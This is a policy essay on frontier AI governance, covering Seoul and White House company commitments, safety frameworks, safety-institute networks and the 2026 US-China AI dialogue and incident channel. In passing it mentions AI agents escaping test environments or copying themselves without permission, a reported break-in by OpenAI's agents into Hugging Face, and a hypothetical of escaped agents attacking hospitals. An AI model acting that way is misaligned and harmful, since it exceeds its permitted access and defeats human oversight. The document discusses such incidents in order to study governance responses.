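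Twelve of the 20 signatories had published a frontier AI safety policy by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows none for six companies: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices.

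Twelve of the 20 companies (60%) complied, but three of them had frameworks before they signed. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind four days before the Seoul summit. The commitments therefore led at most nine of the 20 companies to publish frameworks, though they may also have affected Google DeepMind's timing.

The dates suggest that the Seoul commitments deserve a good part of that credit. Six of the nine later frameworks appeared in the ten days up to the opening of the Paris summit on 10 February 2025. A published deadline explains why six companies on two continents finished a document within days of each other better than friendship between officials and executives does. Several of the companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, wrote that they were carrying out the Seoul commitments. The EU was also drafting rules that would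 require such frameworks, so some companies might have written one later anyway.

The deadline stopped working once it had passed. All twelve frameworks were out by the end of March 2025, and nobody else on the list published one that year. In July 2026, more than two years after Seoul, two of the seven signatories in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still had none. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies. One of the grades is for safety frameworks:

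| Company | Signed the Seoul commitments | Published a framework | Grade for frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C- |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Yes | No | D- |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F |

The two companies that signed but did not publish got the same pair of grades as the two that never signed. Signing seems to have changed nothing that outsiders can see at the first two companies.

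The grades should be read with some care. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) acknowledged that Chinese companies rely less on self-governance because China already regulates advanced AI. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the graders mostly share the institute's worries. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models openly and leave customers to add safety controls. That may be a fair complaint about the grade, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has not published a document it promised.

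### What the frameworks commit companies to

A company can meet a deadline with a thin document. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

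The standard is demanding for such a young industry, and the scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. But a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have scored much higher by using practices that already existed.

The companies had promised in Seoul to define when a risk becomes intolerable. Yet their scores for defining how much risk they would accept were among the worst, with all twelve below 25%. Many used words like "severe" without saying how to measure severity. They also wrote that they "may consider" pausing development, often without saying who would decide.

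The promise to stop has since weakened further. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its policy and turned several of its commitments into recommendations for the whole industry.

As Chayes and Chayes would expect, the Seoul text's vague wording caused trouble. It lets each company choose its thresholds, so a company can raise one and still claim to comply. But the companies' retreat fits the argument of Downs and colleagues better, because they mostly kept the easy promise to publish something and backed away from the harder one.

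The retreat also shows a limit of common knowledge. Every signatory knew that the others had made the same promise to stop. Companies that feared stopping alone could not be reassured by this for long, because nobody could check whether a rival had reached its threshold.

The governments' promise on thresholds fared worst. In Seoul, the 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out together when a model's capabilities would pose a severe risk, for example by helping someone to build a chemical or biological weapon. They aimed to have proposals ready for the Paris summit, according to the law firm Freshfields. Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi Declaration contains any thresholds. Each company had promised its own document, so anyone could see which ones had failed to deliver, but the thresholds were a joint task and no single government had to explain why they were missing.

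### Sixteen companies and the White House

The most detailed check on voluntary commitments covers a set made slightly before the summits began. In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight promises to the White House, including promises to test their models, protect them from theft and label AI-generated content. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the text's own words. They looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-question pairs. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

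The average score was about 53%. OpenAI scored 83% and Apple 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it. Their average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero means that a company published no adequate evidence, not that it had no protection. A company with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it. The method also inflated some scores. The highest average, 92%, was for labelling audio and images, partly because companies that make neither passed automatically.

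The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association in which companies work together on safety, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged about 40%. The gap could reflect the relationships between members, and the association also publishes guidance that helps them keep such promises. But its members are the biggest developers, with the most staff and the most to disclose, which could also explain the gap. Six of the seven original signatories also belonged to the association, so the effects of early signing and membership are hard to separate. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, but Microsoft had hired away most of its staff in March 2024, which could explain the low score.

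The study also cannot show how much the promises changed companies' behaviour, because nobody recorded what the companies were doing before they signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, six months after making a commitment, what they have done to fulfil it. Nobody withdrew the companies' promises to the Biden White House, even after President Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. Several people interviewed for Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* called such promises a good first step, because they were quicker and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see early versions of possible policies in practice.

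### From promises to law

Two sets of rules have since adopted the idea of a safety framework. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California's law SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation.

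Lawmakers borrowed the structure of the Seoul commitments more than their wording. As under those commitments, a company has to set thresholds, say what it will do when a model reaches them, and write this down for others to read. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) say in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that the EU's code built on the summit commitments. In California, the legislature noted that major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily, and complained that not all of them reported enough. California left out the most demanding promise. Its law, SB 53, requires a company to explain how it decides whether to release a model, but not to hold back a dangerous one.

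This is close to the clearest evidence of a text's own influence, which would be a lawmaker copying it without knowing anyone who wrote it. But personal contacts also helped to spread some of the ideas. According to participants in a July 2026 discussion held by Brookings, a Washington think tank, the incident-reporting rules in SB 53 draw on the International AI Safety Report and a report that California had commissioned. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had praised the relationships formed at Bletchley, was one of the three leaders of the California report. He influenced the state law through that report, although his standing and contacts presumably helped to get it written and read.

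The law may now be effective where the voluntary promise was not. Mistral has signed the EU's code, so it must give regulators the kind of framework that it has not published.

### The scientific report

The International AI Safety Report began with one of the summits' weakest texts, a statement by the British chair on the second day at Bletchley. In it, the chair announced a report on the "state of the science", led by Yoshua Bengio. An interim version was ready for Seoul and the first full edition for Paris.

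Thirty countries, including the United States, nominated advisers for the report's first full edition. The United States did not back the second, published in February 2026, as Chatham House noted that month. The report went ahead anyway because the scientists who write it do not need governments to agree on the text, and they can publish even if an adviser objects or a government withdraws.

Money and staff probably mattered more to the survival of the International AI Safety Report than the chair's statement did. Britain's AI institute provides the secretariat, and continued to do so after the British government refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration. The chair's statement obliged nobody to take over if Britain stopped. But it did give the report official standing, and 30 governments would probably not have nominated advisers to a private project run by Yoshua Bengio.

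Relationships probably helped with recruitment. Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, who had founded the IDAIS dialogues with Bengio just before Bletchley, became senior advisers to the report. Bengio, as its chair, already knew the leading Chinese scientists, which would have made it easier to get them to take part. But these three advisers are so eminent that another chair might well have invited them too.

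The report seems to have influenced how officials describe AI risks. In their summary of the Brookings discussion, Tanner and colleagues write that participants saw different forums converging on similar lists of risks, partly because of this report and a newer one from the United Nations. Participants also said that the report's three categories (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) now appear in Chinese AI law. If so, ideas from the same summit reached both California and Beijing, which is unusual. But the evidence is second-hand, the speakers were anonymous, and Chinese officials could have arrived at such broad categories by themselves.

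Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the 40-member panel that produces the UN's version. The panel presented its first report in July 2026 to a meeting open to all 193 member states. The UN has its own text and mandate for a similar exercise, but it chose the same person to help run it.

### The network of institutes

In an annex to their Seoul declaration, the leaders of ten countries and the EU also said they intended to connect the state bodies that test advanced AI. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists the annex among the summit's outcomes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

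The members started with the problem that two institutes might get different results from the same model, either because the model behaved differently or because the institutes measured differently. For the first meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on one of Meta's models and found that small differences in method could change the results.

In a second exercise in early 2025, led by Singapore and Japan, the institutes tested two models with thousands of prompts in ten languages, including Korean and Kiswahili. Safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English, and human checks showed that the institutes could not fully rely on another AI model to grade the answers. The third exercise, which the members described in July 2025, tested AI agents that carry out tasks on their own. The institutes examined whether the agents would leak sensitive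 information or help with fraud, and how to measure their hacking skills.

Meanwhile, the British and American institutes and the international network changed their names. Three days after the Paris summit ended, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and its new tasks included protecting American companies from burdensome foreign regulation. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator.

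The refusals in Paris had little direct effect on any of this, because the institutes are national bodies with national budgets and did not depend on that statement. The British institute has had roughly £66 million a year. The network costs little to run once its members have paid their own staff, though no summit text obliges them to keep paying.

Personal ties between the leaders can't have been essential either. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, left days before the Paris summit, and the American delegation reportedly included nobody from the institute. Rishi Sunak, who hosted Bletchley, had also left office by then, as had his technology secretary and the American vice-president and commerce secretary who attended. Many of the ministerial ties that Cuéllar hoped later summits would strengthen had lapsed within fifteen months of Bletchley.

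Ties between technical staff are harder to rule out. People who have spent months agreeing how to score the same answers in ten languages must know each other fairly well, which probably makes the next exercise easier. But these ties came from the joint work, much as American and Soviet weapons scientists got to know each other by measuring the same explosions. The shared task gave staff a reason to call each other, and budgets kept them in their jobs.

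The network did lose some US participation. The United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, remained a member but is not among the nine participants listed in the published account of the third exercise. The institutes also do their most sensitive work, testing unreleased models under agreements with individual companies, outside the network.

### Did the summits grow too large?

Critics think the summits have become worse at producing both agreements and relationships. Chatham House argued in February 2026 that membership had "bloated" and that safety now had to compete with promises to spread AI faster. Indian officials expected a quarter of a million people at the New Delhi summit and its exhibition, whereas Bletchley had about a hundred guests, few enough for a minister to speak to a good share of them.

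Velasco and colleagues had given a similar warning in a memo before Paris. They reasoned that only a few companies build the most advanced AI, but nearly every technology company has a stake in jobs or misinformation. A summit on all these subjects would need far more guests and could get stuck on old quarrels over social media. They suggested splitting each summit in two, with a core group of leading AI countries and companies working on advanced AI and a larger gathering discussing public benefits. Some of the 30 people who wrote the memo had worked on the summits or for AI companies, so they had an interest in the series continuing but also knew how it worked.

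One objection to small summits is that they leave out most of the world. At a session in New Delhi, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said that small states cannot dictate the rules for AI that comes from elsewhere, but can turn scientific findings into policy and pay for testing. Her Malaysian counterpart, Gobind Singh Deo, described a safety network that South-East Asian countries had set up in 2025. He warned that standards have no effect in a country without an agency to enforce them. Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) summarises the session.

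The network's broad membership has already improved its work. A group of only the United States, Britain and Canada would have been much less likely to test safeguards in Kiswahili. Small meetings can also take place during a crowded summit. AI Safety Connect, which organised the New Delhi session, held closed-door workshops and scientific discussions with senior industry figures that week.

It is hard to tell how much damage the larger guest lists did, because American policy changed at the same time. Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit. A meeting of 28 countries might have produced an equally weak text that February, or one that the United States also refused to sign.

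The 2026 meetings provide a little evidence on this question. In June the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met AI executives at a working lunch in Évian, France. A month earlier its ministers had updated a scheme under which AI companies publish answers to a questionnaire about their safety practices. Tanner and colleagues report that the leaders' texts did not mention the scheme, so a small group of close allies can also leave a commitment unmentioned. Macron's small meeting in November produced more specific promises than the New Delhi summit, but neither the United States nor China signed them.

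A UN consultation gives the critics better evidence about why agendas widen. Before the meeting of all 193 states in Geneva in July, the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. If most governments want help using AI, inviting more of them will tend to move the agenda away from safety. A defender of large summits could reply that these governments will not help with safety unless they also get something they want.

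Several of the Brookings participants were fairly positive about the UN meeting, and more than one called it the first real chance for governments in the global South to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract. Participants also saw governments beginning to form rival groups. At a meeting in Washington in June, 34 countries joined the United States in a statement on AI's opportunities. In Shanghai in July, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. Participants noted that no Western country had joined it, and some thought it was mostly for show.

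They doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much that autumn unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific, such as responding to an incident involving a model that anyone can download.

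## US-China dialogues on AI and the incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. By then, Chinese and American experts had been discussing AI in unofficial meetings for almost seven years, and that spring one of the Chinese hosts had called in print for stronger communication about major incidents. The channel is therefore a good test of whether ideas move from unofficial talks into policy.

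### The unofficial dialogues

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing began a Track II dialogue on AI and international security in October 2019. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026 (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*). More than 30 people attended the thirteenth round, in Dubai in November 2025, including Colin Kahl, who had headed the Pentagon's policy office until 2023. According to CISS's account (2025), participants discussed a scheme for sorting AI risks into tiers, worked through specific scenarios, and compared what each side means by "loss of control".

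The dialogue's published output over seven years of meetings includes three reports on terminology. These are useful because the two sides can use the same term to mean different things. An American expert might say a model is out of control once it copies itself to another computer without permission, while a Chinese expert might use the phrase only for a model that nobody can shut down. Their governments could then agree to report every loss of control and still disagree about whether the first case counts.

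The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) put more weight on statements that participants sign by name. At Ditchley Park near Oxford in October 2023, the scientists asked AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. In Beijing the following March, they listed things no AI system should do, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or helping someone design weapons of mass destruction. In Venice in September 2024, they proposed that national safety authorities work out incident reporting and emergency plans together. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked for red lines that outsiders could verify. The London statement of 2026 focuses on cyberattacks and biological misuse, which is closer to what the two governments now discuss.

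Other unofficial talks have covered AI along with trade. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations has published conclusions from a dialogue on the digital economy (NCUSCR, 2025) that are fairly blunt for a consensus document. They mention American curbs on Chinese electric cars and on exports of AI chips, and make recommendations to both governments. A Track 1.5 series that started in 2023 met in Beijing on 25 August 2026, with Chinese government agencies and the Asia Society among the participants. AI was also on the agenda, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

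All these organisers have to decide how much to publish. The 2023 handbook by Guest and colleagues, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends a confidentiality rule and suggests considering a public readout, but the two can conflict. Participants who expect a public statement may spend the meeting defending its wording instead of admitting doubts, and an employer or government can hold a signature against the person who signed. However, officials who were not in the room cannot cite a private conversation.

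IDAIS handles this by keeping the discussion private and publishing only what people will sign. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue publishes definitions and has each side publish its own project reports, so neither has to endorse the other's policies. Both solutions hide the disagreements. A reader of the Venice statement cannot tell which proposals some participants talked the others out of, or whether a Chinese participant had already tested the wording with a ministry. Privacy also carries a risk that confidentiality rules do not remove, because a frank session on how a model might help somebody make a pathogen could teach the participants something that few people should know.

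### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on official AI talks in November 2023, and their governments held the first round in Geneva on 14 May 2024. That round produced no decisions, deliverables or joint statement, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) attributes this partly to who attended. The United States sent technical experts led by White House and State Department officials, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted into politics and trade. The Chinese co-chair ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, according to Geopolitechs' *China’s readout of the first Sino-U.S. intergovernmental dialogue on AI*.

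The two governments held no second round before Biden left office. But in Lima that November, Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither leader made the promise conditional on the other's. Each government already thought the restraint sensible, and they negotiated only when and how to announce it.

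Official interest revived in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that it would not publicly release its Claude Mythos model, which had found previously unknown flaws in software. In May, Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, spoke of a protocol to keep models like Mythos away from "nonstate actors", and by July he was due to lead the American side. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that China wanted technical engagement instead of political talks and would need about a month to decide which ministries to send.

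The dialogue then became part of the trade negotiations. Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September for the eighth round of the two countries' economic consultations. Five days later, just after Trump and Xi met in Washington, the White House announced that the two leaders had agreed on a regular AI dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The next session was due by November.

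In a speech on 10 November about the coming summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI.

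It is unclear whether the November session of the dialogue took place. Gilad Abiri still described it as scheduled for that month in a column for the Chinese outlet Caixin on 24 November, and neither government appears to have announced a session by early December. Officials may have met quietly, or the two governments may count the Shenzhen summit as the session. If they missed the date, that would be a poor start. The American-Soviet naval agreement required a meeting every year, but according to public accounts, the September agreement set only this deadline.

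### Two versions of each agreement

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 20 September | The AI dialogue now exists, and the United States has proposed an alert system | The two teams "held dialogues on AI-related issues" |
| Washington, announced 25–26 September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", a channel for incidents, and an agreement to call AI "super intelligence" | A "China-US AI Dialogue" and a channel for AI incidents |
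| Shenzhen, 19 November | Humans must take part in military decisions that involve AI | The two countries should ensure that AI always stays under human control |

Xinhua's report on the New York talks, carried in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), does not mention an alert system. Beijing may have been unwilling to confirm an American proposal before its president had agreed to it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) confirms that both governments announced the channel six days later, so Bessent is not the only source for its existence.

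The US and Chinese governments use different names for the subject. Trump prefers "super intelligence", and the White House said China had agreed to use that term. Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun still referred to "the artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", as quoted in The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The wording could matter later, because a channel for super intelligence incidents might cover only the most advanced models, while a channel for AI incidents could also cover a navigation error on a cheap drone.

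It is unclear whether the 2026 talks in New York continue the 2024 talks in Geneva. China's commerce ministry called the New York talks the countries' "first dialogue" on AI under the trade mechanism, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports, but the foreign ministry had used almost the same phrase for Geneva. Different ministries led the two meetings. If the New York talks are a separate dialogue, any ties formed in Geneva are of little use to them. Even if they are not, the Biden officials who led the American team in Geneva have left government.

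The Shenzhen agreement is the vaguest. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) covers an interview in which Bessent said both that humans should be involved in "any" military decision made by AI and that AI should not act alone in "major" military actions. An AI system that picked a target on its own in a minor border clash would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. The Chinese wording in the table, which is Caixin's headline for Xi's remarks, is broader still because it also covers civilian AI. The headline of Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

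Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations calls the result of the May summit "a mutually useful ambiguity", in which both sides claimed stability but meant different things by it. Such ambiguity can help governments agree, and it is tolerable in a statement about their general relationship. It would be dangerous in an alert system, because one side could wait for a warning that the other did not think it had to give.

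### Did the ideas come from the dialogues?

Four of the official steps resemble ideas that participants in the unofficial dialogues had discussed. To show that the ideas came from those dialogues, we would also want to know who took them to the government and whether the government would have had them anyway.

The pledge on nuclear weapons fails the last test, at least for the United States. In 2022 the American, British and French governments had already promised to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. Kahl headed the Pentagon's policy office when the United States made its promise and joined the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue only after leaving government, so in his case the idea went from the government to the dialogue. The unofficial talks could still have made the pledge more acceptable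 in Beijing, where the Tsinghua centre had connections through its founding chair, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. But no public record shows her or anyone else making that case to Xi's advisers.

The incident channel is easier to trace to earlier proposals. The Venice statement had proposed cooperation on incident reporting two years earlier. Before Trump's May visit, Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, wrote that the two countries should strengthen communication channels for major AI incidents because a government might mistake a system failure for an attack. Bessent gave nearly the same reason in November, when he said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

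Yet a warning line between rivals is an obvious idea, so an earlier proposal for one in the dialogues is only weak evidence that they contributed to the channel. Washington and Moscow have had such a line since 1963, and journalists soon compared the AI channel with it. Suppose we start with a 30% chance that the dialogues contributed. If they did, somebody in them would certainly have proposed the channel beforehand. If they did not, there is still, say, an 80% chance that somebody would have proposed it. Finding an earlier proposal then raises the 30% only to about 35%. If the idea were unusual, with only a 20% chance of coming up by coincidence, the same discovery would raise it to 68%.

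Events could also explain the talks and the alert system. MacCarthy and Schonander call the Mythos announcement the turning point for renewed talks. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, too late to explain the decision to hold a dialogue but two months before Bessent announced the American proposal for an alert system. Neither government has publicly said that the break-in led to the channel, but officials probably had it in mind when they designed the system.

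The closest match is in the dialogue's agenda. That autumn 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to core participants in Track II and to somebody involved in the Chinese negotiations. Its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* lists three subjects on which the November talks could make progress. The first is how to classify and grade AI risks, including which kinds of behaviour count as a serious loss of control. The Dubai meeting had covered both risk grading and loss of control a year earlier. This resemblance is more specific than the one over a hotline, and the same people could plausibly have briefed both groups. But the article names nobody who did, and Chinese regulators had included principles for grading AI risks in their own safety framework in September 2025, two months before Dubai.

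The fourth resemblance is the Shenzhen agreement on military decisions. In the June collection, Sun Chenghao, a researcher at CISS, suggested extending the nuclear pledge to other strategic weapons and using unofficial talks to work out the scope. Five months later, the leaders reached an agreement that went beyond nuclear weapons. However, Pentagon policy has required human judgment over the use of force since 2012, so again the American side already had its own version of the idea.

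So the dialogues probably helped prepare some of the language, and they may have done more. No case here is as well documented as that of the sealed seismic stations that Pugwash scientists proposed in 1962.

AI entered the official talks through a relationship formed in trade negotiations, not in an AI forum. Bessent and He had been negotiating over tariffs since the spring of 2025, and when the two governments needed somewhere to discuss AI, they added it to a meeting the two men already planned to hold. It is hard to say whether their acquaintance mattered or only their jobs did, since any treasury secretary would have faced the same vice-premier. Either way, people who want a government to take up an AI risk may do better to brief its trade negotiators than to hold another meeting of AI scientists.

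### Does trust have to come first?

After the New York talks, two analysts gave the journalists Lim and Kok nearly opposite views on whether the US and China had to trust each other before they could make substantive progress. George Chen, a partner at the American advisory firm The Asia Group, called the meeting a success because both sides had committed to keep talking. "The substance will come only after mutual trust is built," he said. Sun, who thought the alert system could become the first US-China mechanism for AI crises, said it did not require "strategic mutual trust" beforehand, only that both sides acknowledge some shared vulnerabilities.

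Chen and Sun disagree partly because they have different things in mind. Chen's examples of sensitive matters for later meetings were AI weapons and distillation, the practice of training a model on the output of a rival's. A government that makes concessions on either has to worry that the other side will cheat. Sun was talking about contact points, categories of incident and emergency procedures. Neither side gains by giving the other false emergency contact details.

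The timing supports Sun, at least on agreeing to a channel. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, and said the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation groundless. Twelve days later Bessent and He discussed the alert system, and by the end of the month both governments had accepted it. They can hardly have come to trust each other in that time.

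Using the channel is harder. Imagine that AI agents from a Chinese laboratory are attacking American hospitals, and American analysts think there is a 70% chance it is an accident. Beijing sends a message that the agents escaped from a test. Suppose it would send that message 95% of the time if the story were true and 90% of the time if the attack were deliberate. The message would then raise the analysts' estimate only from 70% to about 71%.

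Suppose the message includes the addresses the agents are using and the passwords they have stolen, so that the hospitals can shut them out. A government that had really lost control might send this 80% of the time, and a deliberate attacker only 10% of the time, because doing so would ruin the attack. The analysts would then be 95% sure it was an accident. The Americans could check whether the addresses and passwords worked, so they would not need to trust anybody in Beijing to reach that conclusion. Sun's view is therefore strongest if the two sides agree in advance on what a warning must contain.

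But someone in Beijing has to decide to send those details, which would show the Americans a good deal about a Chinese laboratory's work. Chen has a point here, because a government that expects its rival to exploit the information will delay or send only useless messages. Shared vulnerability is a strong reason to warn about criminals who have downloaded a dangerous model, since both countries are potential victims and neither is to blame, but a weaker reason to admit a mistake by one's own laboratory.

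Several American experts would start between the two positions. MacCarthy and Schonander want "ongoing ties" between technical staff in government agencies, who would exchange methods without bargaining over them. Talks on red lines and release restrictions would follow only after a minimum of trust had returned. At an October Brookings event described in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan suggested starting with "selective sharing" about incidents that were already public. Discussing a known incident reveals little, and it would show each side how the other classifies events. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue for "a habit of talking" in the title of *Before the first AI crisis*.

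According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants the governments to go further and agree to constrain China's AI development and, to a lesser extent, America's. At the Brookings event, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as the framework for now because he thought the two countries saw the risks too differently and lacked the data for such negotiations. If Lewis is right, the technical exchanges are worth having even for people who want McGuire's agreements, because the exchanges could supply some of the missing data.

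### What the governments have not settled

Axios, the South-East Asian press and Chinese state media raised much the same questions after September. It is unclear what would trigger an alert. Bessent has mentioned uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. The Chinese list of subjects for November included which events to report, how soon, what information to share, and what should happen to a side that fails to report. The last item is surprisingly demanding, since a penalty for failing to report would make the channel much stronger than the earlier US-China hotlines, which China has often declined to answer.

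If the threshold is low and the two sides report every model that briefly leaves its test environment, the duty officers will get so many alerts that they may ignore a serious one. If the two sides report only confirmed harm abroad, the warning will usually come too late to prevent anything. They could send routine notices for the first kind of event and call for the second, but only if they agree on the categories. This is presumably why the Chinese side wanted to begin with those.

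As of 17 November, public statements had not specified who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Treasury has led for the United States, while China's commerce ministry speaks for the trade talks and its foreign ministry for the dialogue. An alert about a runaway agent would need a quick technical judgment, and trade officials would have to find somebody who could make one. The mismatch in Geneva could easily happen again. MacCarthy and Schonander mention a rumour that China was considering sending Cai Qi, one of the seven most senior leaders of the Communist Party. Cai would bring authority, but would need experts at hand to discuss how a model got out of its test environment.

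Response times depend heavily on the companies, which will usually know about an incident first. California's law SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger, and the report goes to a state emergency office that has no direct channel to Beijing. If an American company took all 15 days, Beijing would learn of the incident two weeks late even if Washington then alerted it within minutes. Since November 2025, Chinese rules have given most network operators four hours to report a serious cyber incident, and operators of critical infrastructure one hour. Those rules cover network security, so a company might not have to report a model that misbehaved without causing an outage or a data leak.

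Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private companies were the missing element. He thought both countries could easily set up the mechanism but doubted that they would use it effectively. The unofficial dialogues may be ahead of the governments in involving companies. Fu Hongyu, who directs AI governance research at Alibaba, spoke on a CISS podcast that included a segment on how industry could bring first-hand experience to Track II. A laboratory scientist can explain in an unofficial meeting what usually goes wrong in tests, which would help officials write sensible categories, but cannot promise that the company's lawyers will let anyone report such failures.

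Even if all these questions were settled, the channel would help only after something had gone wrong. Abiri therefore proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent's planned exchange on testing before release would be a step in that direction, but it would not oblige anybody to use the methods discussed. When Trump agreed to the channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

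### Chips in the same week

On 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also covered data centres in other countries where Chinese companies rent computing power. On 24 November Caixin reported that the United States had put several South-East Asian companies on its export blacklist, including one linked to Alibaba.

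Bessent saw no contradiction between safety talks and competition with China. He said that keeping a human involved in military operations had "nothing to do with competition", and that American laboratories needed to stay ahead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Many experts agree that the two subjects should be kept separate. MacCarthy and Schonander want export controls kept out of the dialogue, and McGuire, who favours much tighter controls, thinks they would not prevent cooperation on safety. The Cold War gives this view some support, since the United States and the Soviet Union ran a hotline for decades while trying to deny each other military technology.

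Chinese commentators are less relaxed. Asia Times reported that in July they argued Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and that they expected more American controls to follow. The American press can also give Chinese officials reasons for suspicion. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat quoted by Chow, defended the talks on the grounds that they would help the United States understand China's weaknesses in AI, and spoke of "how to exploit" them.

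Chip controls could do the most damage by discouraging reports. Suppose a Chinese company loses control of a model running on advanced chips in a rented data centre in Malaysia. A useful warning would have to include where the model had been running. The US government could then use the warning to cut off the company's access to those chips, so the company would have a strong reason not to tell Beijing, and Beijing not to tell Washington. Friendly relations between the two presidents would not weaken those reasons much.

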